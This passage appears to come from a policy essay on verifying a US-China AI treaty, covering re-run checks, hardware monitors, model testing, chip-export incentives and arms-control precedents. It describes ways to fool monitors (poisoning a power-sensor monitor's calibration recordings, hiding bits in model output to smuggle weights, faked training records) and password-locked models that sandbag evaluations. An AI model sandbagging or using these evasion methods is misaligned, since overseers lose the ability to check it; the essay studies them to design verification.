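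Inspectors can check a training run by repeating only part of it. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as it learns. Inspectors can start from one checkpoint, repeat the training that followed and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

Suppose inspectors check a share *f* of all jobs, and the host has hidden *n* forbidden jobs behind false entries. Each forbidden job escapes with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of catching at least one is

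1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If inspectors check 1% of jobs, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 forbidden jobs, but less than a 10% chance of catching any if there are only 10. To have a 95% chance with 10, they would have to check about 26% of all jobs. These figures assume that re-running a job always exposes a false entry. If it did so only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of the 300 would fall to 78%.

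A large training run is easy to catch this way. A 90-day run with hourly checkpoints has 2,160 one-hour stretches. If the company disguised all of them as something else, a 1% sample would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of missing every one. If there were only a few requests for help with a pathogen, the sample would probably miss them.

### When honest results differ

An honest company can fail this test because computers round numbers. If a machine that keeps three significant digits starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips add millions of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many customers' requests the chip is handling at once.

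Inspectors could ignore small differences, but a cheat could then hide information in them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a host could hide about 0.1 bits in each token of text its models produce. With 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to carry a one-terabyte model out of a monitored data centre in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the cheat controls all the output.

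*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of this noise is predictable. On the same type of chip with the same software, repeated runs gave identical results to the last bit. The exceptions came from software that added numbers in whatever order they arrived. A company would need to record the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it had divided the model among chips, and how many requests each chip was handling together. Only the last changes from moment to moment.

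Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that, in tests on a small language model, exactly reproduced the arithmetic of four types of Nvidia chip. Inspectors could therefore check results without relying on the host's chips. If 0.1% of records are false, checking 3,200 answers chosen at random gives a 96% chance of finding a false one, however many records there are. For a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time, Cankaya calculates that the basic arithmetic for a daily check of this size would occupy about three server processors, and that imitating the chips would multiply this by at least ten. But an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that imitating AI chips would multiply the computation by around 10,000. Finding out which estimate is closer will require a test on a large model, which nobody has yet done.

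These results cover inference (running a finished model), but the limits that negotiators discuss most often concern training. Training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order more often than inference software does. Developers can use versions with a fixed order, and Cankaya notes that DeepSeek describes doing so for its V4 model with little loss of speed.

*Vosti (2026)* describes an inference system that always gives the same output for the same input. It produced text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as the repeatable mode of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, but more slowly than vLLM's ordinary mode. A treaty could require companies to accept the slower speed. According to *DiFR (2025)*, inspectors can be expected to keep needing statistical comparisons where companies use a mixture of chips and software, and these comparisons leave some room for cheating.

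### False records and missing ones

A host could also invent a record that passes the test. Baker and colleagues describe "training" code that overwrites a model with one prepared earlier. Inspectors who re-ran the code would get the same model, although no training had taken place. A host might do this to hide how it had really made the model, or to claim that chips had been busy when they were free for secret work. Inspectors can make this harder by requiring a random starting point and a random order for the training data, and by checking that the model has memorised some of the data it was just trained on. Researchers have done little testing of these defences, and a clever host may find a way round them.

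A simpler way to cheat is to leave the forbidden job out of the record, because checking a sample of the record would not reveal it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world to fingerprint all the data passing through. If the host left a job out, the fingerprint of its results would match nothing in the record. Glass splitters in the optical cables would give each country its own copy of the signals, so neither would have to trust a processor made by the other. They have not built a demonstration device, but expect one to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. A host could still do secret work inside the building if it got the results out another way, such as on a disk carried out by hand.

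Physical sensors can monitor chips for secret work as it happens. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the patterns of the declared work (answering requests and standing idle) and raised an alarm at anything else. Kimpson then hid training in several ways, such as alternating it with declared work, running both at once and changing the timing of its steps. On the test day, the program caught all 188 episodes of training mixed with declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

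Kimpson also showed how to defeat the monitor. The inspectors set its alarm threshold using recordings of honest work on the host's own chip. When Kimpson added training to those recordings, making up about 5% of the total, the monitor missed every part of one hidden training run and raised no extra false alarms that might have warned the inspectors. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and later test the monitor with training similar to what a cheat would hide.

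The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and the disguises did not adapt to the monitor. Earlier tests in 2026 had used programs trained on examples of forbidden work. According to Kimpson, these programs recognised 97% to 98% of workloads correctly in normal conditions, but one of them detected only 43% of training under the most effective disguise.

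False alarms would also be a much bigger problem in a real data centre, because one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 an hour at a site with 100,000 chips. Inspectors could respond only when many chips raised an alarm together. That would suit a search for large training runs, but it would miss small ones.

Inspectors can also add up the work. If the re-run jobs explain nearly all the computing that a site could have done, there is little room for anything else. Take 100,000 chips, each of which completes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, like the chip in the earlier calculation. They provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 97% of these, the other 3% could still do about

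0.03 × 72,000,000 × 1.4 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is three times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, but less than 1% of a limit of 5 × 10²⁶.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method that does not require inspectors to see any code. Inspectors could allow fast connections only within groups of, say, 128 chips, and very slow ones between groups. Text is small enough to pass through a slow connection, but chips that train a model together must exchange huge files. Training a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, produces about 200 gigabytes of corrections at every step. Compression would shrink this, and a single group working alone for a year could still complete about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The restriction would therefore help enforce a high limit on training, but not one as low as MIRI's.

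None of these methods covers machines that the host has not declared. To find those, inspectors depend on chip counts, intelligence gathering and people willing to talk.

### Testing each other's models

Even a complete record of how a company trained a model does not show what the model can do, so the model also has to be tested. The least demanding step is to exchange test methods, as Bessent has proposed. If American testers gave a model ten attempts at a task and access to the internet, while Chinese testers gave it one attempt and no tools, the same model could look dangerous in one country and safe in the other. Common methods would make the results comparable.

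Sharing the questions is riskier. A developer who had them could train a model to fail those questions without losing its other abilities. The two countries could agree on the type of test and the scoring, and each could keep some questions secret until the test.

A joint evaluation before release would go further. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties: testing the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and having tests that work.

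Fingerprints can largely solve the problem of confirming that a company deploys the same model that was tested. The testers record a fingerprint of the model's weights, and inspectors later check that the weights the company runs for its customers match it. But companies often adjust their models after release, and every adjustment changes the fingerprint. An agreement would have to say which changes require a new test, because a little extra training can remove a model's safeguards.

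Confidential computing could let one country run its questions on another's model without seeing the model's weights or revealing the questions. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. But Britain and an American company have little reason to attack each other's systems. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could keep out a determined state, so rivals would probably need a trusted data centre for this too.

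The greatest difficulty is with the tests. A poor score may mean that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that the testers prompted the model badly, or that the model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). A government could make a model sandbag by training it to perform well only when a user types a password. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues built such models in 2024 and found that further training on a few good examples of the hidden skill often restored it without the password. Foreign testers would therefore want permission to retrain the model as well as question it, which few companies would welcome.

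A rival has more reason to believe a test that finds a danger than one that finds none. If Chinese testers watch an American model plan an attack on a power grid, they know it can plan one. If the model fails, they know only that they did not get it to succeed. They also cannot know whether a more capable model exists elsewhere.

China would learn more from joint testing than the United States would. Americans can already download China's open-weight models and test them at home for as long as they like, and American government testers have done so. Chinese testers can question most leading American models only through the companies' services, where a company can see their questions and block them. Washington might accept this imbalance in return for access to models that Chinese laboratories have not released. By early December 2026 neither government had announced a joint test of any model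 before release.

### Why conduct and military use are harder to check

All these methods work best on large training runs, which occupy thousands of chips for months. A forbidden use of AI can be over in minutes. The computing needed to run a model is roughly

2 × (number of weights in use) × (number of tokens).

A model with 100 billion weights that reads and writes a million tokens while breaking into a bank therefore needs about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The chip in the earlier calculation could do that in about eight minutes. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.5 billion times as much computation. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They think chip security and network taps might also catch small-scale use of a frontier model, but physical sensors and staff reports probably would not.

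Inspectors who found the right computing job would still have to judge whether it broke the rules. Re-running the job can prove that a model searched a bank's software for flaws, but the bank may have asked for the search. Even a complete record of the computation would not settle what counts as "unduly" gaining power or as unsupervised AI research. A training limit is easier to check, because inspectors only have to compare the amount of computation used with the amount allowed.

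A model may also behave well in every test and later break a rule in circumstances that nobody tried. Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers could design AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 models after a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for much more capable ones. A rival would also need evidence that a model would in fact refuse, and tests could again miss the circumstances in which it wouldn't.

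Military use adds secrecy to these difficulties. A drone can recognise targets with a small model on a cheap chip that does not appear in any inventory of data centres. A software update can also allow a drone that needed an operator's approval to attack without it. To verify human control, an inspector would have to see the current software on every drone, which would reveal how to jam or deceive them. Few armies would accept this, even in peacetime. Records of who approved an attack, like those in the clause suggested earlier, cannot show whether the commander considered the decision first.

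For limits on conduct and military use, governments will therefore have to rely much more on intelligence, evidence from incidents, and each side's interest in complying.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union developed a method for verifying a treaty together before they ratified it. By the mid-1980s neither had ratified the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, their 1974 agreement to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, because they disagreed about how to measure the size of an explosion.

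From abroad, scientists estimated a bomb's power from the earthquake waves it produced. A simplified version of the relationship is

*m* = *a* + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*,

where *m* is the magnitude of the waves, *Y* is the power of the bomb in kilotons and *a* depends on the rock. The rock beneath the main Soviet site carried waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a formula based on American tests made Soviet bombs look too large. If *a* was wrong by 0.3, the estimate was wrong by a factor of about 2.5, and a legal test of 100 kilotons looked like an illegal one of 250. The Reagan administration did not trust estimates from a distance and wanted its own instruments on the Soviet site.

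Senior specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the two governments decided to compare their methods by both measuring two real explosions, one at each country's test site. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and the American secretary of state, George Shultz, signed the agreement in 1988.

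Soviet scientists moved into the Nevada site and Americans into the one at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. The Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once* reported in June 1988 that 34 American technicians were already there. The United States also flew in tonnes of drilling and measuring equipment. The Americans' preferred method, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and did so faster if the bomb was more powerful. Pulses sent down the cable showed how fast it was shortening.

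The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. In a statement that day, the White House claimed that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective without being intrusive, and urged the Soviet Union to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The experiments also helped with seismic measurement, which Moscow had preferred, because scientists could compare the seismic readings with measurements made beside the bomb and correct the formula.

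In June 1990 the two countries signed a new verification protocol that included both methods. For any test planned to exceed 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the explosion on site, use seismic stations on the tester's territory, or do both. The treaty took effect that December. The experiment had moved the two countries from arguing about whether measurement was possible to negotiating when to use it. It was not the only cause of the agreement, because relations had improved greatly under Gorbachev, and his government's wish to improve them further gave it more reason to let American technicians in.

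The United States and China could run a similar trial before they agreed on any limit for AI. Each could let the other's engineers fit taps and sensors to a small data centre that ran only published models. The host's staff would hide forbidden training among the declared work on days they kept secret, and the visitors would try to find it. Neither country would have to reveal a frontier model, and both would learn how often the methods failed. The hidden training would be essential because a government that broke an AI agreement would try to fool the instruments, which nobody was trying to do at Nevada or Semipalatinsk.

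*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports (2026)* suggests that checks on exported chips could test methods that a later AI agreement would need. American companies and their customers could begin without a treaty. But China would only be the target of these checks, so it would have little reason to trust the results. It would need to examine the devices used in the checks and use them on American chips as well. Both countries would also have to repeat the trial whenever a new generation of chips changed the patterns that the sensors were trained to recognize.

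## Making compliance worthwhile and keeping the agreement in force

Inspectors can report a breach, but a government will keep an agreement only if it would lose more than it would gain by cheating. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the longest-running attempt to create that incentive for a dangerous technology.

### The bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons because they had exploded one before 1967. All other members accept nuclear safeguards and promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology and commits members to share it. It also commits every member to negotiate "in good faith" towards nuclear disarmament, but sets no date.

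In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining the treaty in 1991, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined after agreeing to give up the Soviet warheads on their territory. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit, as the statistical evidence described earlier suggests. American promises to defend allies such as Japan and Germany also gave those countries less reason to build bombs.

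The civilian nuclear help was risky. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military threats.

The lasting grievance over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is about disarmament. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen by more than 80% since 1986, mostly through American and Russian decisions made outside the treaty, but all five countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states are modernising their weapons. In 1995 members extended the treaty indefinitely, so states without the bomb could no longer threaten to let it lapse, which had been their best means of pressing for more disarmament. In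 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their usual restrictions, which gave it much of the benefit of treaty membership without the obligations.

An AI agreement that let the United States and China keep their strongest models while others held back would invite the same complaint. It could reduce the resentment by setting deadlines for the two powers' commitments and by limiting its benefits to members.

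### What an AI agreement could offer

| Offer | Who would want it most | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Gulf states, and Chinese companies if Beijing lets them buy | Future deliveries only | The buyer trains a forbidden model |
| Access to leading models through a company's service | States without a frontier laboratory | Within minutes | The user copies the model by distillation |
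| Safety research | Any developer | No | Some of it also makes models more capable |
| A share of the benefits, such as cheap computing or medical tools | Developing countries | Future help only | Donors stop paying |

Safety research is a poor reward for compliance because governments can't take it back once they have shared it. They also have their own reasons to share it, since a safer Chinese model protects Americans too. Access to models is easy to withdraw, but China has its own models and gives many of them away, which makes access to American models less valuable to other countries as well. A share of AI's benefits matters most for bringing in developing countries, as the Montreal Protocol's fund did. For the Gulf states, and perhaps for China, the most valuable offer is computing power.

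### Supplying the Gulf monarchies

American deals with Gulf states show what closed autocracies will accept in return for chips. In November 2025 the United States let the Emirati company G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes this conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, Soliman (2026) calls these requirements vague and wants Washington to publish them. He also considers the sale modest, since a one-gigawatt data centre needs about 500,000 chips.

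The United Arab Emirates got better terms in July 2026, and its government agencies and a list of approved companies can now receive advanced chips without a licence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. G42 and its affiliate Core42 have this approval for only 270 days, after which they must become "U.S. companies" or apply again. The UAE has promised to prevent the diversion of American technology and to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*.

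A short approval helps enforce conditions. If G42 breaks its promises, Washington can let the approval lapse in April 2027 without having to agree on a punishment.

The published conditions are meant to stop chips or technology from reaching China. None deals with dangerous AI, and they would not obviously stop G42 from releasing a model that could help make a pathogen. Washington could add conditions such as advance notice of large training runs and prompt reports of incidents. It would have considerable leverage, since Saudi Arabia and the UAE both need American approval for their chips, and Humain plans about three gigawatts of data centres by 2030, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). But that leverage depends on a reliable reward, and the Gulf states will have less reason to comply if Trump keeps his promise to stop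 American companies from building data centres abroad.

### Selling and refusing chips to China

In January 2026 the United States began reviewing applications to export H200 chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would deny them. Exporters must certify that the customer has sufficient security and that American buyers will still have enough chips, and an outside laboratory in the United States must test the chips, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The government also charges a 25% duty.

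Chips are a weak reward for compliance if the other government would rather do without them. Few of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China by the summer. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes a senior official who told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal". Yet Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) describes government records showing that American companies asked to send more than 3.4 million AI chips to Chinese groups over six months. The Commerce Department approved 879,868, about a quarter. Some of the approved chips may have been other models or meant for sites outside China, but American refusals clearly do not explain the whole shortfall. Beijing also decides which purchases to allow. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026)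 reports that ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries only in August.

Chinese companies have also rented computing power abroad. Before the United States tightened its rules, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected foreign data centres to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips to supply another 7%, according to *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (The Business Times, 2026).

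The restrictions of 16 November 2026 target this trade. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre they know will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". If the data centre will not identify its customers, officials will presume the supplier knew. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because the department thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up in China.

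The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

At the performance estimated earlier, 760 such chips could complete a training run of about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. That is more than twice the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, but less than 1% of a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule therefore allows ordinary business use but makes it hard to train a frontier model in a single foreign data centre without a licence.

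Chinese companies can still rent computing power inside the United States. Renting gives Washington more control than selling them chips would, because an American data centre operator can cut off a customer at once, while chips already in China would keep working if relations broke down. An agreement could offer China more rented computing power in return for limits on training. But Beijing would have to accept that Washington could cut off access, and Chinese companies would have to trust American operators with their models.

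### Whether chip controls help or hurt

Supporters of export controls think they give the United States something to bargain with. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues instead that the controls block progress on international safety rules, which would be of little use without China, and that they have not stopped Chinese companies from keeping pace. Like Bauschard, it warns that fear of falling behind could push China to act against Taiwan.

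Some evidence suggests that controls speed up self-reliance. After the November rules, shares in China's largest chip manufacturer rose by as much as 9% because investors expected more demand for domestic chips. Brian Wong, of the University of Hong Kong, told The Business Times that China's priority was to stop depending on the United States "within the next two to three years". But China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, before the main American controls of 2022, and it has restricted purchases of chips that the United States was willing to sell. The controls have probably accelerated a policy that China would have followed anyway.

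The two governments agreed to an AI dialogue while the controls were in force, so controls do not always prevent cooperation. But they have damaged trust. China's foreign ministry complained that the November rules, which came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting, violated an understanding between the two countries. If Chinese officials believe this, they will give less in return for the next American promise.

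Controls also give the United States bargaining power only if it is willing to relax them. Restrictions that stay the same whether or not a government limits its AI give it no reason to do so. Amodei wants to negotiate on safety while keeping the controls, and Bessent also treats the American lead as something to protect. Neither position is unreasonable, but each rules out relaxing the controls, which is the most valuable offer the United States could make.

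If Washington has already promised restraint on chips in return for gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, it cannot offer the same restraint in return for AI safety. According to The Business Times, the trade truce rested partly on a tacit exchange in which Washington held back new technology restrictions and China kept selling it critical minerals. China also has strong leverage. It produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). After the November rules, China threatened countermeasures but then extended the suspension of its ban on mineral sales to the United States until 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser, of the German Marshall Fund, stresses in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that general licensing requirements and a ban on sales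 to the American military remain.

China's growing chip industry also affects how good verification has to be. Suppose a government would gain 10 by cheating and lose 50 if caught, mostly in chip supplies. By the earlier rule for when cheating pays, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If its own factories reduced the loss to 25, inspectors would need a 40% chance of catching it. As foreign supplies become less important, an agreement needs either better inspections or other penalties.

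### Responding to a breach

The mildest response to a suspected breach is to ask about it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a commission in 1972 where officials could discuss such questions in private. Soviet officials complained there about shelters that hid American missile silos from satellites, and the Americans eventually changed the shelters. American officials asked about new Soviet silos, which turned out to house launch-control posts. An unexplained rise in a data centre's power use might also have an innocent explanation. But because a forbidden training run might take only 90 days, an AI agreement should require an answer within days, followed by an inspection if the answer is unconvincing.

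If the breach were real, the injured side could stop supplying chips or computing power. Ending access to rented computing would take effect immediately, but stopping chip sales works slowly. If a country bought the same number of chips every year and used each for five years, it would lose only a fifth of its stock in the first year. A forbidden run would be over long before the year ended, so the threat of ending sales has to deter the breach in advance.

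Someone also has to decide whether a breach has occurred. The United States, China and Russia could each veto a finding in the UN Security Council, as Russia did to protect Assad. Under the Iran nuclear deal, UN sanctions would return within 30 days of a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, so Iran's allies could not use a veto to block them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI agreement could similarly make each chip shipment depend on a new certificate of compliance.

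Wider sanctions on trade and finance have a mixed record. Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues judged about a third of the twentieth-century cases they studied to be at least partly successful. In 1997 Robert Pape re-examined their 40 successes and accepted only five. Sanctions would be especially difficult between the United States and China, because each can hurt the other. In 2025 Chinese controls on mineral exports helped persuade the United States to back down in the trade war.

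Sabotage is the most severe response short of war. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and enriched more uranium. Attacks can also make inspection harder. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran restricted access to them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency could no longer verify the location of about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium.

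### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes making sabotage the main way to restrain AI, with or without a treaty, an approach it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors start with a country that seems about to build AI far beyond human ability. It might use that AI to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and harm everyone. Its rivals therefore have strong reasons to stop it, first by spying and secretly sabotaging its training runs, then by openly attacking its computers or power supply, and perhaps eventually by bombing its data centres. A government that expects this will not try to dominate. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great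 powers are already in this position. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining what would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities, and increasing transparency.

Deterrence of this kind depends on several assumptions:

- Rivals can recognise a dangerous project before it succeeds.
- They can disable it for long enough to matter.
- The country building it believes that they would attack despite the risk of retaliation.
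- Both sides have roughly the same idea of what would provoke an attack.

If the four assumptions were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%. The 80% figure is invented, but the example illustrates why critics do not have to refute every part of the argument.

In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that governments could see enough of a rival's progress or reliably stop it. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak because a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, when there is no doubt about what has happened, but it would have to sabotage an AI project before the danger was certain. Training could also be spread over many sites, and a laboratory that lost a data centre might still have copies of its model elsewhere.

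In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI accepts the basic idea but thinks the proposed trigger comes too late. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about AI that rapidly improves itself, which may be hard to see from outside and may move too fast for anyone to respond. Abecassis wants earlier and clearer limits. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that nuclear deterrence also worked without perfectly clear limits, and that governments can reduce the uncertainty by talking to each other.

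That is a reasonable answer about the trigger, but sabotage still conflicts with inspection. A government that declares its data centres to inspectors also gives its rival a list of targets. If it expects the rival to use the list, it has good reason to hide some sites or put them underground, which makes both inspection and sabotage harder. Some risk of sabotage will exist whatever an agreement says, and it may discourage the most reckless projects. But relying on sabotage to enforce the agreement would make governments less willing to accept the inspections it needs.

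### How a training limit ages

Even if nobody breaks an agreement, a fixed limit on training compute weakens as methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of roughly 2.8 a year. The estimate is uncertain, and others put the rate higher.

If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, the effective compute that a fixed limit allows after *t* years is

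effective compute = original limit × *r*^*t*.

If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, then after two years a fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would permit models that would have needed 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the agreement was signed. If they become 6 times as efficient each year, the figure is 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. To hold capability steady, the limit would have to fall by the same factor each year.

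| Years after signing | Effective compute under a fixed limit of 10²⁶ | Limit needed to hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁶ to 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ to 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ to 4.6 × 10²³ |

A limit that began at 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to 10²⁵ in about 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one. At that level, outside observation is no longer much use for checking compliance. The two governments should therefore start building an inspection system when they sign, even if satellites are enough to check the first limit.

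These figures assume that progress continues at the same rate under the agreement. It might slow, because laboratories need large experiments to find and test better methods. But the figures also leave out gains from letting a trained model spend longer on each problem, which a training limit does not restrict.

Scheduled revision is the obvious remedy, but its effect depends heavily on what happens to the limit if the parties disagree. If the old limit stays in place, a party that wants faster development can get its way by refusing to revise it. If the limit falls automatically by, say, two-thirds a year unless both sides agree otherwise, the party that wants more caution has the advantage. Automatic reduction is safer, because a government that finds the limit too strict has a reason to negotiate, whereas a limit that is too loose may fail before anyone notices. The parties could also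 test new models to judge whether the limit was falling too fast or too slowly.

The Montreal Protocol shows that countries can revise limits without negotiating a new treaty. Its members can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change binds every member without ratification by each legislature. The United States and China would not let other countries outvote them on frontier AI, but they could let a joint technical committee adjust the limits within a range set by the treaty.

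### New START and the talks in Shenzhen

An expiry date makes governments reconsider an agreement, but it can also leave them without one. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads and 18 inspections a year. The treaty permitted only one extension, which the two countries used in 2021.

Inspections under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, ended years before its limits expired. They stopped during the 2020 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation because of Western support for Ukraine, though he promised to keep to the limits. When the treaty expired in February 2026, nothing replaced it. By contrast, when the 1972 agreement on long-range missiles expired in 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they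 would continue to observe it while they negotiated a successor. An AI agreement could make such an extension automatic, for example by keeping its limits and inspections in force for two years after expiry unless a party formally withdrew.

Trump wants China to join the next nuclear agreement. Kang explains in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that China wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts first, because they have more than 5,000 warheads each and China is believed to have just over 600. If all three halved their arsenals, the United States and Russia would each still have about eight times as many warheads as China. Under a shared ceiling of 1,000, they would each have to give up more than 4,000, while China could build nearly 400 more.

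Limits on AI raise the same problem. By the rough estimate quoted earlier, the United States has five times as much AI computing capacity as China. Freezing both countries' capacity would preserve that advantage, while an equal ceiling at China's present level would require the United States to give up four-fifths of its capacity. A limit on the size of each training run is easier to accept, because both countries can already reach it and neither has to scrap any chips. It would also give each side something it values, since China could catch up in the capability of its largest models and the United States would keep its advantage in how many models it could train and run.

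Trump, Putin and Xi's meeting on 19 November produced a declaration with no specific nuclear reductions and no timetable for negotiations, according to Lotz (2026) in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*. The declaration also covered oil products and the immunity of state officials from prosecution. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association says in Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* that the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks.

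Linking several subjects can help governments reach an agreement, since one may give way on chips to get something on trade. But once the agreement is in force, the link also allows an unrelated dispute to damage it. Russia stopped carrying out New START because of a war unrelated to warhead numbers. The AI dialogue is similarly vulnerable to trade disputes. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the day after China extended its suspension of the minerals ban, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. The two governments could use trade concessions to reach an AI agreement and still include a clause saying that a later trade dispute is no reason to suspend it.

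### Channels that close in a crisis

Communication is especially vulnerable because a government can cut it off without giving up any weapons or money. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, China fired ballistic missiles into the waters around the island, and the next day cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States, including meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs and crime. Senior military contacts did not resume for more than a year. Officers on both sides therefore had fewer ways to explain an accident during the most dangerous weeks, when ships and aircraft from both countries were operating near Taiwan.

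China did something similar in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. The United States tends to treat such contacts as protection for both sides, while China often treats them as a benefit it can withhold. American officials say their Chinese counterparts have compared crisis channels to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed. In this view, a reliable channel makes it safer for American forces to operate near China, which Beijing wants to discourage.

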